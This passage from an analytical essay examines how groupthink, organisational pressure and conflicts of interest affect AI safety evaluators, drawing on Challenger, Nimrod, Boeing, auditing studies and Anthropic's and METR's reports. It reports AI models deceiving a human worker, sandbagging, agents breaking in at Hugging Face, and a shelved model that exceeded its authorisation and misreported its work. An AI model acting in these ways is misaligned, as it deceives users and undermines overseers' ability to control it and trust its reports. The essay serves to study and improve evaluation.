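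The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out the evaluators' position. This open letter, published three days after Bogen's article, has more than 100 signatories. It was not written in response to the charge, but one of its five conditions addresses it. That condition is that companies should embed several evaluation organisations with differing viewpoints and expertise, and encourage them to report where they disagree with each other and with company employees. Bogen signed the letter, as did Rumman Chowdhury, one of Kalkar's co-authors, so the two sides are close to agreement on what should happen.

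People involved in the Forum also pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, its standard for independent evaluation. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objected that AEF-1's employment question covers only staff who currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, so someone who left either one last month would pass. Even a stricter employment rule would miss most of the monoculture problem. METR, for example, promises to disclose any conflict of interest it cannot remove, but evaluators do not disclose having learned about AI risk from the same few papers.

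The letter's call for several evaluators is sensible, but the benefit depends on how strongly their errors correlate. By the formula, if the errors of OpenAI's four outside assessors correlate at 0.5, the four are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones. At 0.1, they are equivalent to about 3.1. No one has measured this correlation, but a developer could do so by planting known flaws in test models, giving the same models to each outside team and to its own staff, and recording which flaws they all miss. This would reveal far more about their shared errors than a map of who used to work with whom.

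Some evidence counts against the strongest version of the charge of groupthink. Anthropic's public report put the company just short of a threshold that METR thought it had plausibly crossed, a disagreement we would not expect if METR's evaluators simply thought as the company does. But the two were disagreeing about a number within a framework they both accepted. Groupthink would show up more in the questions that no one asks, and people who worry mainly about everyday harms think the field already leaves such questions unasked.

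### Shared belief in danger

Shared beliefs could make researchers too ready to find danger, although critics of evaluators usually expect close ties to make them lenient. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) made this case in *Lessons from a Chimp* about research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models itself, so they were criticising their own field.

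"Lessons from a Chimp: AI 'Scheming' and the Quest for Ape Language" compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers who had raised such animals almost as their own children took this as a new phrase. They recorded the most impressive episodes without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance. Herbert Terrace, who began with the same hopes for a chimpanzee named Nim, eventually recorded every session and counted the sign combinations. He found that the trainers had been cueing Nim without realising it, and that Nim's longest sequence, of sixteen signs, was a repetitive request for an orange.

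Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in the work on scheming. In one famous example, GPT-4 deceived a human worker into solving a test meant to keep out bots, but the researcher had suggested using the worker and did the browsing for the model. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to give wrong answers and they did, which could just mean that models follow instructions. Other studies give a model two conflicting goals inside a menacing story, but much the same behavior would alarm no one if the model were wavering between two desserts to recommend. The papers also describe their results in terms of what models "understand" or "pretend".

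They suspect that the community contributes to this. Most of the papers come from "a small set of overlapping authors" who expect very powerful AI soon and are sincerely worried about it, which creates a risk of groupthink. The groupthink claim is the least supported part of their argument. Overlapping authorship is at most one of Janis's conditions for groupthink, and they offer no evidence that anyone suppressed a doubt. Shared training could produce the same papers without any pressure to agree. Their complaints about missing controls are much stronger, and hold whatever the cause.

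They also answer several likely objections. One is that researchers are only worried about future models, and they reply by pointing to titles and abstracts that make claims about present ones. Another is that AI changes much faster than chimpanzees do, so a study that waits for every control could be useless by the time it appears. They concede this but think the field had favoured speed too much. A third is that one example is enough when the worst case matters. They compare this to judging a tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out, when nobody can tell from a single call whether the player cheated or made a mistake. The comparison is fair if the question is how often a model schemes, or whether it schemes at all. But one well-documented example of a harmful action, whatever the motive behind it, can refute a safety case that claims the action never happens.

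The hardest objection is that scheming could be catastrophic, so researchers should accept weaker evidence of it. Summerfield and colleagues reply that letting the stakes influence how one reads the evidence leads to confirmation bias and groupthink. A verifier can respect both points by using the stakes to set the threshold for approval, and estimating the risk from the evidence alone. A verifier who considers a wrongful approval 99 times as bad as a wrongful refusal should refuse any system with more than a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, so there is no need to exaggerate a 5 per cent chance to 50 per cent.

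Their paper dates from July 2025, and some of the evidence has changed since. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents a year later seriously weakened the idea that harmful behaviour appears only in scenarios researchers write to produce it. Establishing what the agents were trying to do still requires systematic recording and counting, as Terrace did with Nim.

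## Pressure from the organisation

Even researchers who record and count every session work for someone or depend on someone's cooperation. Organisational pressure is the influence of an organisation's schedule, hierarchy and expectations on a verdict. In Haugen's terms, it is a societal bias. An engineer who fully understands a fault can still sign the approval, and a manager can cause this without giving an order or making a threat.

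A deadline limits how much evidence verifiers can collect. A reversed burden of proof makes them show that a system is dangerous, when the developer should have to show that it is safe. Repeated exceptions gradually lower the standard. Verifiers who report to the people they check may keep quiet about what they find. Official inquiries into one space disaster and two kinds of air disaster documented all four of these pressures.

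### Challenger and the burden of proof

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped through the joint. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by William Rogers, found that engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had argued the evening before against launching. The forecast was below freezing, and they advised waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier shuttle flight.

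NASA managers on the conference call objected, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted them to wait until April. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, and a senior executive told the head of engineering to think like a manager instead of an engineer. They returned and recommended launching. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer, against the views of their engineers.

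Roger Boisjoly, one of those engineers, testified that the group had to prove the launch was unsafe, whereas a flight review normally requires proof that it is safe. A reviewer who puts the chance of disaster at 30 per cent would refuse the launch if approval required 95 per cent confidence that it was safe, but would approve it if refusal required 95 per cent confidence in disaster. Setting the threshold $D/(D+H)$ to 0.95 gives $D = 19H$, so the second rule only makes sense for someone who thinks a needless delay is 19 times as bad as losing the crew. Presumably no one on the call believed that, but the reversed burden of proof implied it.

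Much of the evidence the engineers needed was already in NASA's records. That evening, the discussion of temperature covered only flights on which the O-rings had been damaged, and those flights showed no clear pattern. The commission added the undamaged flights. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If damage had nothing to do with temperature, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

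$$\binom{7}{4}\bigg/\binom{24}{4} = \frac{35}{10{,}626} \approx 0.003.$$

This is strong evidence that cold was bad for the seals, though it doesn't prove that the next cold launch would end in disaster. The group missed this evidence because they had looked at only a selected part of the data.

Engineers first saw an eroded O-ring in 1981, after the second shuttle flight, although the design did not allow for any erosion. As the shuttle kept coming back safely, NASA and Thiokol came to accept the damage. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared this to Russian roulette. Twenty-four successful flights are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because at the 95 per cent confidence level they are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 12 per cent per flight ($0.883^{24} \approx 0.05$).

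Small exceptions also add up. If each review accepts a reading up to 20 per cent worse than the last accepted one, five reviews can raise the accepted reading to about 2.5 times the original limit without anyone approving a large change. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this process the normalisation of deviance. She argued that managers mostly followed the rules and that each accepted anomaly became a precedent for the next, and she rejected the idea that they had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

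If Vaughan is right, replacing the managers would have changed little, and a written limit that nobody could relax without new evidence would have helped more. Her account explains the years of accepted damage well, but I find it less convincing for the final evening, when engineers objected and their managers overruled them.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared most of the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had been the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

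According to Haddon-Cave, the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about thirty years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise. BAE rushed the work and cut corners. It left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and about 30 per cent "unclassified", and did not tell its customer how much work remained. The ministry's priorities had also changed after years of cuts. A former senior officer told the inquiry that in the 1990s people had needed to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 they needed to be on top of their budgets to get ahead.

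A deadline does more damage when everyone already expects a favourable answer. A team that is sure an aircraft is safe will see an unfinished hazard analysis as missing paperwork, so it has less reason to ask for more time than a team that thinks the aircraft might be dangerous. Haddon-Cave proposed calling safety cases "risk cases". The new name may not change much, but it better describes the writers' job, which is to find out what could go wrong.

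The Nimrod inquiry supports the worry that safety cases invite confirmation bias, but Ladkin's objection applies here too, since the same people could have filled in a checklist just as carelessly. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider confirmation bias a credible objection and find little serious research on whether safety cases improve safety. They also point out that money spent on a safety case probably comes out of another safety activity. A careless safety case can therefore do harm even if nobody relies on it.

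### Boeing's authorised representatives

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, delegates much of this work to manufacturers' employees. Boeing's authorised representatives act for the FAA, but Boeing pays them and makes decisions about their careers.

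The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which published its final report on the Boeing 737 MAX in September 2020, obtained Boeing's 2016 survey of its representatives. Of those who replied, 39 per cent perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. If an approval needed five representatives chosen at random from that group, the chance that none perceived such pressure would be $0.61^5$, or about 8 per cent.

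The survey measured how many people felt pressure, but not how many changed a verdict because of it. The true share who felt pressure could be higher or lower than 39 per cent. People who fear consequences may not report pressure in their employer's survey, while people with a grievance may be more likely to respond.

The committee also found that representatives had failed to pass on important information. In a simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would react within about four seconds. Some representatives knew about the test but did not tell the FAA. Their silence shows how much the FAA depended on people who worked for the company it was regulating, but it does not prove that they felt pressured, because they may have thought that Boeing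 had dealt with the problem.

The FAA has good reasons to delegate, since a manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft better than anyone else and the agency has too few specialists to check every part. Direct government employment does not remove the pressure either, as the committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour.

### Sixteen members of staff

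Accident inquiries follow disasters, so they cannot show how often similar pressure does no harm. The staff survey behind Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is a useful comparison because METR criticised the survey but still accepted the company's conclusion.

Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Its safety policy required extra safeguards for any model that could. The company's automated tests had become too easy to settle the question. On one set of research tasks, Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would let it confidently answer no, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.61. On another task, the model made a program run 427 times faster with an experimental set-up. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold improvement.

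Anthropic acknowledged that its case for ruling out the capability was "more tenuous than for any previous model". This has something in common with the O-ring case, in which a warning sign also appeared and the organisation turned to other evidence that the system was acceptable. But Anthropic had deliberately set the 0.6 limit low, as a point for closer scrutiny rather than a sign of danger. It also published the scores and prepared a separate report on sabotage risk, as its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

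The judgement then rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already replace one. Several of the last five also gave answers that seemed to conflict with this, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection.

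METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* reports that one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but the person's answer to the actual question is still unknown.

| Answer | At first | After the follow-up | In the risk report's summary |
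|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unlikely within three months | 11 | 15 | 16 counted as a no |
| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Anthropic published the original split in its system card, the technical document that accompanied the model. The risk report gave only the final result, that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

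The answer options were a bigger problem. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so all 16 respondents would have ticked the same box whether they put the chance at 40 per cent or 1 per cent. Even if everyone answered honestly, the survey could not support a claim that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1 per cent, or letting people enter any figure.

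The survey's wording also hinted at the expected answer. The table with the crucial question was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months, which could anchor people on a low estimate, although the survey's opening was neutral enough in describing it as a main input for ruling the higher safety level "out or in". The question also specified "modest" improvements to the model's tools, but the risk report left out "modest", which made the result sound slightly stronger.

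Anthropic chose a broader sample than in earlier surveys, which had concentrated on the heaviest users. It reasoned that the heaviest users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, though it admitted that people with less experience of a model know less about what it can do. Either choice is defensible, but the broader sample also gave lower estimates of how much the model helped, so a company that wanted a low estimate would have had a good reason to cite for choosing it.

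METR doubted that staff can judge such questions accurately at all, based on its own trials of AI-assisted programming. In its best-known trial, from 2025, experienced developers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. If Anthropic's staff also overestimated AI's help, their answers would have made Opus 4.6 look more capable than it was. METR's objection is therefore a reason to distrust the survey, but not to think that it understated the risk.

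### Asking only the dissenters again

Suppose that 30 per cent of people change their answer when someone asks them again, whichever answer they gave first. Anthropic started with five dissenters, meaning people who did not answer "unlikely". Asking only those five again leaves an average of

$$5 \times 0.7 = 3.5$$

dissenters. Asking all sixteen again leaves

$$5 \times 0.7 + 11 \times 0.3 = 6.8,$$

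because some of the eleven also change their minds. The same people, with the same tendency to reconsider, produce about half as many dissenters under the first method. Nobody has to put pressure on anyone for this to happen. As with the shuttle's damaged flights, the error comes from looking closely at only one part of the data.

The size of the effect depends on the assumption that both groups change their minds equally often. If people who misread the question tend to imagine an easier threshold, most of the mistakes will be among the dissenters. If only 5 per cent of the eleven change their answers, asking everyone leaves about 4.1 dissenters, not much more than 3.5.

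Random changes of mind are also a poor explanation of what happened at Anthropic. If each person had a 30 per cent chance of changing their answer, the chance that at least four of five would do so is about 3 per cent. Either most of the five had misunderstood the question, or the conversations influenced them. The numbers are the same in both cases, so only what was said in the conversations could show which explanation is right.

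Anthropic was sensible to follow up on contradictory answers, but it could have checked the other eleven answers in the same way. Estimates of how much the model raised productivity ranged from 30 to 700 per cent. If an employee reported a gain of 700 per cent but called replacement unlikely, that would be worth asking about too. A fairer method would be to decide in advance what counts as a contradiction, check all sixteen answers for it, and have someone who doesn't know the first answers ask the questions again.

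It would also have helped if Anthropic had decided in advance how many affirmative responses would indicate that the model had crossed the threshold. It said only that it would expect "many affirmative responses" for such a model, and five out of sixteen might not have counted as many. The company could perhaps have reported five dissenters, explained why it disagreed with them, and reached the same conclusion.

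### What METR made of it

METR rated the one-sided follow-up a minor issue. It thought employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey, but had no reason to think anyone had pressed these five strongly. It had seen only summaries of the conversations, so this is weak evidence either way. The employees were like Boeing's representatives in that their employer knew who had given which answer. But they were only giving an opinion, and nothing suggests that any of them feared the consequences.

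METR considered the coarse answer options and the miscounted reply more serious. It also objected that the survey asked about the wrong danger. If AI did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research, progress could speed up enormously without any researcher being fully replaced.

METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion, both because of its own tests and because the public had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. That public use is good evidence, but Anthropic did not have it when it decided to release the model. METR began its official review on 6 March, about a month after the release. The later evidence therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion but does not show that Anthropic had enough evidence at the time.

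Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review but did not, and it redacted nothing. The review also led to corrections. METR dropped two of its objections from a second version because it expected Anthropic to report the missing answer and restore the word "modest". METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a later pilot in which the companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report.

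By August, Anthropic was instead asking whether AI had doubled the pace of progress. This question is closer to the danger METR had described. METR had also recommended tracking measures of progress as well as improving the surveys, though Anthropic may have had other reasons for the change. The better measure still left room for judgement, as the dispute over 1.97 showed. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complained that Anthropic several times conceded versions of his objections in the August report without changing its conclusions. An organisation might do this because it is under pressure, or because it has weighed the objections and found them too weak to matter.

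### Shorter tests and a shelved release

Deadlines are a common complaint about AI testing. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test its models from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter (Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and one current tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

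How much a shorter testing period matters depends on how much testers can do in a day. Suppose a fault takes 30 days to find on average, with the same chance of finding it each day. Testers with five days find it with probability $1 - e^{-5/30}$, or about 15 per cent, and testers with six months almost certainly find it. If automation lets them do six times as much per day, five days give them a 63 per cent chance. Faster tools can therefore make up for some of the lost time, but testers would have to work 36 times as fast to offset a cut from six months to five days. Some problems also can't be found faster, such as those that appear only after people have used a model for weeks.

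Anthropic provided more direct evidence about its own deadlines. Its staff used Opus 4.6 to fix and analyse the tests of Opus 4.6 "under time pressure", and the company warned that teams in this position may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It also left out 3 of the 40 challenges in one cybersecurity test, partly for lack of time. The omission hardly matters when the model solves nearly all the others, but the admission is useful because companies rarely say which tests they skipped because of a deadline.

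OpenAI's decisions in 2026 suggest that release schedules do not always override safety concerns. In August, the company said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release, expanded safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

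On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a later version it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company had found high levels of deception and a tendency to go beyond what users asked without checking back. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model was less lazy than before but fell short in staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done.

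This was a costly decision, and it came shortly before OpenAI's conference for software developers. It is good evidence that an internal safety verdict can stop a release at the company, but weaker evidence that OpenAI's testers are free from pressure in general. Customers dislike a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so safety and sales favoured the same decision. OpenAI was also under scrutiny after its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which gave it a reason to look careful. A harder test is whether OpenAI would hold back a model that customers wanted to buy because of a danger they would never notice.

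The reports from 2025 and the decision in 2026 are also compatible, because a company can give testers too little time and still act on the problems they do find. To judge how much pressure testers are under, outsiders would need a list of the testers' objections, the time they asked for and what managers decided in each case, including cases where the company released the model on schedule.

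## Money and conflicts of interest

AI testers may depend on the developer for their income. A verifier has a conflict of interest when they stand to gain or lose from their verdict, whether or not this influences it. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million more for consulting. Enron collapsed the following year, after Andersen had approved accounts that hid much of its debt. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. That describes a deliberate choice, but many psychologists who study auditing think most conflicted auditors never face such a choice, because they come to believe what suits the client.

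### Corruption and moral seduction

A corrupt verifier knowingly misreports their judgment for gain. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) describe an unconscious process they call moral seduction. They theorize that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. An auditor might accept one doubtful entry because the client's explanation is reasonable, then a slightly more doubtful one the next year, without ever deciding to mislead anyone.

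A verifier's drift towards its client is very hard to detect in a single evaluation. Suppose a verifier grades 200 ambiguous transcripts, and an impartial grader would count half of them as violations. If a slight lean towards the client lowers the verifier's rate to 45 per cent, the expected count falls from 100 to 90. Such counts vary by about 7 through chance alone, so a difference of 10 could easily be chance. Over twenty evaluations, the expected totals are 2,000 and 1,800, and chance variation is only about 32. The lean is then obvious, but only to someone who has kept all the records and knows how an impartial grader would have judged the transcripts.

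Penalties deter people who know they are doing wrong, but do little about a verifier who sincerely believes the verdict. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest* attributes much of the problem to this unintentional bias rather than to bribery. According to Management And Accounting Web's summary of a 2002 article by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, research shows that even slight ambiguity is enough to bias judgements, so stricter accounting standards are unlikely to help much. Evidence about AI systems is often ambiguous too. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic in October had several plausible interpretations.

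### Experiments that assign a side

Researchers can separate lying from sincere bias by paying people for private accuracy after they have worked for a client. Someone who was only pretending should then give a more accurate judgement in private. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) found that people's judgements shifted towards the party they were affiliated with even when they had clear incentives to be objective. The participants' public and private judgements were consistent, which suggests that they believed what they had said.

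The 2002 article describes an experiment of this kind. Participants all read the same facts about a fictional company for sale, and each played the buyer, the seller, or an auditor for one of the two. The auditors then estimated what impartial experts would say the company was worth, and were paid for accuracy. Even so, the estimates from the seller's auditors averaged about 30 per cent higher than those from the buyer's auditors. In a second study, 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous cases. They were about 30 per cent more likely to find that the accounts followed the rules if they imagined that the company itself had hired them. This imagined relationship affected their judgments even though no client was paying them or could fire them.

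Unlike role-players, real auditors have reputations to lose and lawsuits to fear. In a debate over these findings, a critic, Nelson, argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was riskier than reform. The two sides disagreed about which mistake would be worse as well as about the evidence, so the dispute is partly about inductive risk.

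Daniel Murrie and colleagues ran a more realistic test in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how dangerous some sex offenders were, and led some of the experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. All of them scored the same files with the same two standard instruments. The prosecution's experts tended to give higher risk scores. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations, so if the scores follow a normal curve, the average prosecution expert scored that offender higher than about 80 per cent of the defence experts did. The gaps were generally bigger on a psychopathy checklist, which takes a lot of interpretation, than on an instrument based mostly on countable facts such as past convictions.

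This study applies the swap test to the client's interest. It probably understates the problem in real trials, because the researchers assigned experts to sides at random, while lawyers choose experts whose views they already know. The experts showed less bias when the scoring method left less room for interpretation, which is encouraging for AI verification.

*Ethical Dilemmas in Auditing* reports a test of moral seduction with 80 experienced auditors, who read a hypothetical scenario about a troubled company. They were reluctant to issue a formal warning to investors because they feared it would put the client out of business. The paper interprets their reluctance as unintentional bias, but it could also be a value judgement. A mistaken warning can destroy a sound company, and an impartial auditor may take that harm into account.

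### When the inspected party is the customer

The organisations that auditors examine also hire, pay and sometimes fire them, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* points out. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied how this affects audit reports, using nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory's owner paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when a member of the audit team had audited the factory before. These are correlations, and factories that pay for their own audits may differ from the rest, for example by being better prepared.

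Competition between inspectors can make them more lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), by Victor Bennett and colleagues, examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests from more than 11,000 private garages in New York State. Garages with more local competitors passed cars at considerably higher rates, and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Drivers wanted a pass, and the people who breathed the exhaust were not customers, so competition did not improve the inspections as it improves service in most markets.

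A developer can also profit from choice when every verifier is honest. Suppose each of five evaluators, working independently, has a 30 per cent chance of passing a system that ought to fail. A developer who can keep trying until one of them passes it will succeed with probability

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83.$$

The published verdict is wrong 83 per cent of the time, even though no evaluator has favoured the client. Kalkar and colleagues describe the same practice before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities and went to another agency if the first did not give the top rating. Investors relied on ratings that did not reflect the real risk. Requiring developers to register every evaluation before it starts, and to publish the failures, would remove much of the advantage of seeking out a favourable evaluator.

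### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that changing who pays an auditor can change the verdict comes from Gujarat, India. Large polluting plants had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Plants chose their auditors and often paid them less than proper measurements would have cost. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a two-year trial that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked on with the regulator.

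They randomly assigned 240 of 473 plants to keep the existing system and the other 233 to get a new one with four parts.

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
3. Independent technical staff repeated a random fifth of the measurements soon afterwards, a procedure known as a back-check.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

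Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles. Independent measurements put the true share at 59 per cent. Many of the reported readings were just under the limit, as if the auditors had decided in advance that the plants would pass.

These figures imply that the reports were nearly worthless. Of 100 plants, 59 break the limit and 41 comply. Even if all 7 plants reported as violators do break the limit, so do 52 of the other 93. A plant with a clean report therefore has a 44 per cent chance of complying (41 in 93), compared with 41 per cent without any report.

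Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report a reading falsely as compliant. If the 52 false passes fell by that proportion, to about 10, a clean report would mean an 80 per cent chance of compliance. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group, with the largest cuts at the plants that had polluted most. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

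The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Random assignment might account for most of the improvement, or auditors might have started measuring properly because they could afford to or because they knew that someone might check. The accuracy bonus began a year after the other changes, but any difference between the two years could also reflect growing experience with the system. The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator whom the plants feared, and they might not have polluted less if the auditors had reported truthfully to somebody with no power.

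The results also cannot separate corruption from moral seduction. Readings that cluster just below a limit suggest that many auditors misreported knowingly, whereas AI evaluators are more likely to become biased without realizing it. Random assignment should help with both problems, since an auditor who gains nothing by pleasing the plant has no reason to lie and less reason to fool themselves. Back-checks are harder to apply to AI. A second team can put another probe in the same chimney, but no instrument measures the true risk from a frontier model. Verifiers could still back-check the parts of an evaluation that have checkable answers, such as benchmark scores and the grading of transcripts.

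### Why disclosure can backfire

Disclosure is much easier than reorganising a market. The verifier states the conflict, and readers decide how far to trust the verdict. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested whether this works. Estimators guessed the value of the coins in a jar after seeing it briefly from a distance. Each received a recommendation from an adviser who had examined the jar closely.

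Advisers who earned more when the estimator was accurate recommended about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the estimator guessed too high recommended about $20 if this arrangement was not disclosed to the estimator, and about $24 if it was. Disclosure reduces an overestimate only if it increases the estimator's discounting of the advice by more than it increases the adviser's exaggeration. Here it increased the exaggeration by about $4 and the discount by less, so the estimators ended up further from the truth and the advisers earned more.

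Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest may exaggerate because they expect clients to discount what they say, or because they feel that clients who have been warned can look after themselves. Cain later examined the shortcomings of disclosure in a dissertation, including which organisational settings reduce or worsen them.

Later experiments found both further harms and some benefits from disclosure. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in 2013 that clients who learned of a conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when a third party made the disclosure or when clients could decide in private. Sah and Loewenstein (2015) found that conflicted advisers gave more biased advice when they knew the client could get a second opinion. But in 2014 they had found that advisers who could turn down a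 conflict often did so if they would otherwise have had to disclose it. Disclosure is therefore most useful when the verifier can still remove the conflict. If the conflict is unavoidable, a reader learns that the verdict may be biased but not by how much.

### Who pays AI evaluators

Evaluators of frontier AI in 2026 have several sources of income. METR takes no money from frontier labs, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone make biological weapons, asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and accepts nothing from others. It discloses the arrangement in each public report and refuses any funding that depends on the results. Governments pay for their own institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute.

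Transluce depends partly on donations from people who work at AI companies. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from those of OpenAI employees. The donations had no restrictions on their use. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves and, as of early November 2026, had never carried out a paid evaluation.

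Few organisations publish figures like these, and Transluce deserves credit for doing so. But the policy counts only donors who were employees when they gave. Someone who left Anthropic with a large shareholding in May and donated in June would not be included in the 32 per cent, although their wealth would still depend on the company. The figures also leave out foundations whose money comes from investments in AI. Bak-Coleman considers this a general pattern, in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, which then fund evaluators. He asks how people would react if oil companies had the same ties to the groups that measured their pollution.

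The comparison raises a fair question about public trust, but the direction of any bias is less clear here than in Gujarat, where the plants all wanted low readings. An Anthropic employee who donates to Transluce might want it to be lenient towards Anthropic, strict towards OpenAI, or strict towards everyone because they are worried about AI. Transluce is now assessing OpenAI, so the first motive would be irrelevant and the other two would make it stricter. A reader who learns of the donations cannot tell whether to adjust OpenAI's results up or down.

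### Job offers and future access

A verifier may also hope for a later job at a frontier company. Such a job may pay far more, largely in shares, so a researcher who wants one has a reason to avoid making enemies there. METR's recruitment page advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". That weakens the temptation, but METR is a charity and has no shares to offer.

Future access works like payment even when no money changes hands. Evaluators need models to test, and developers decide who gets them. Let $A$ be the value to an evaluator of being invited back, and let $q_m$ and $q_h$ be the chances of an invitation after a mild report and a harsh one. The harsh report then costs the evaluator

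$$(q_m - q_h)A.$$

If an evaluator has a 90 per cent chance of keeping access after a mild report and a 70 per cent chance after a harsh one, writing the harsh report loses them, on average, a fifth of the value of next year's access, $A$. Working unpaid does not remove this loss, and it may increase $A$, since access is then the main thing the evaluator gets from the company. The evaluator's beliefs about these chances also matter, because a company that would never punish a harsh report can still receive mild ones from people who fear that it might.

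METR's recent history is evidence against the strongest version of this worry. METR publicly doubted that Anthropic was still below Anthropic's own research threshold, and a few weeks later Anthropic gave it far more access than before. Dropping a well-known critic would also attract attention. A small evaluator has less protection, because nobody would notice its absence. When Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI end, OpenAI decides whether to grant more.

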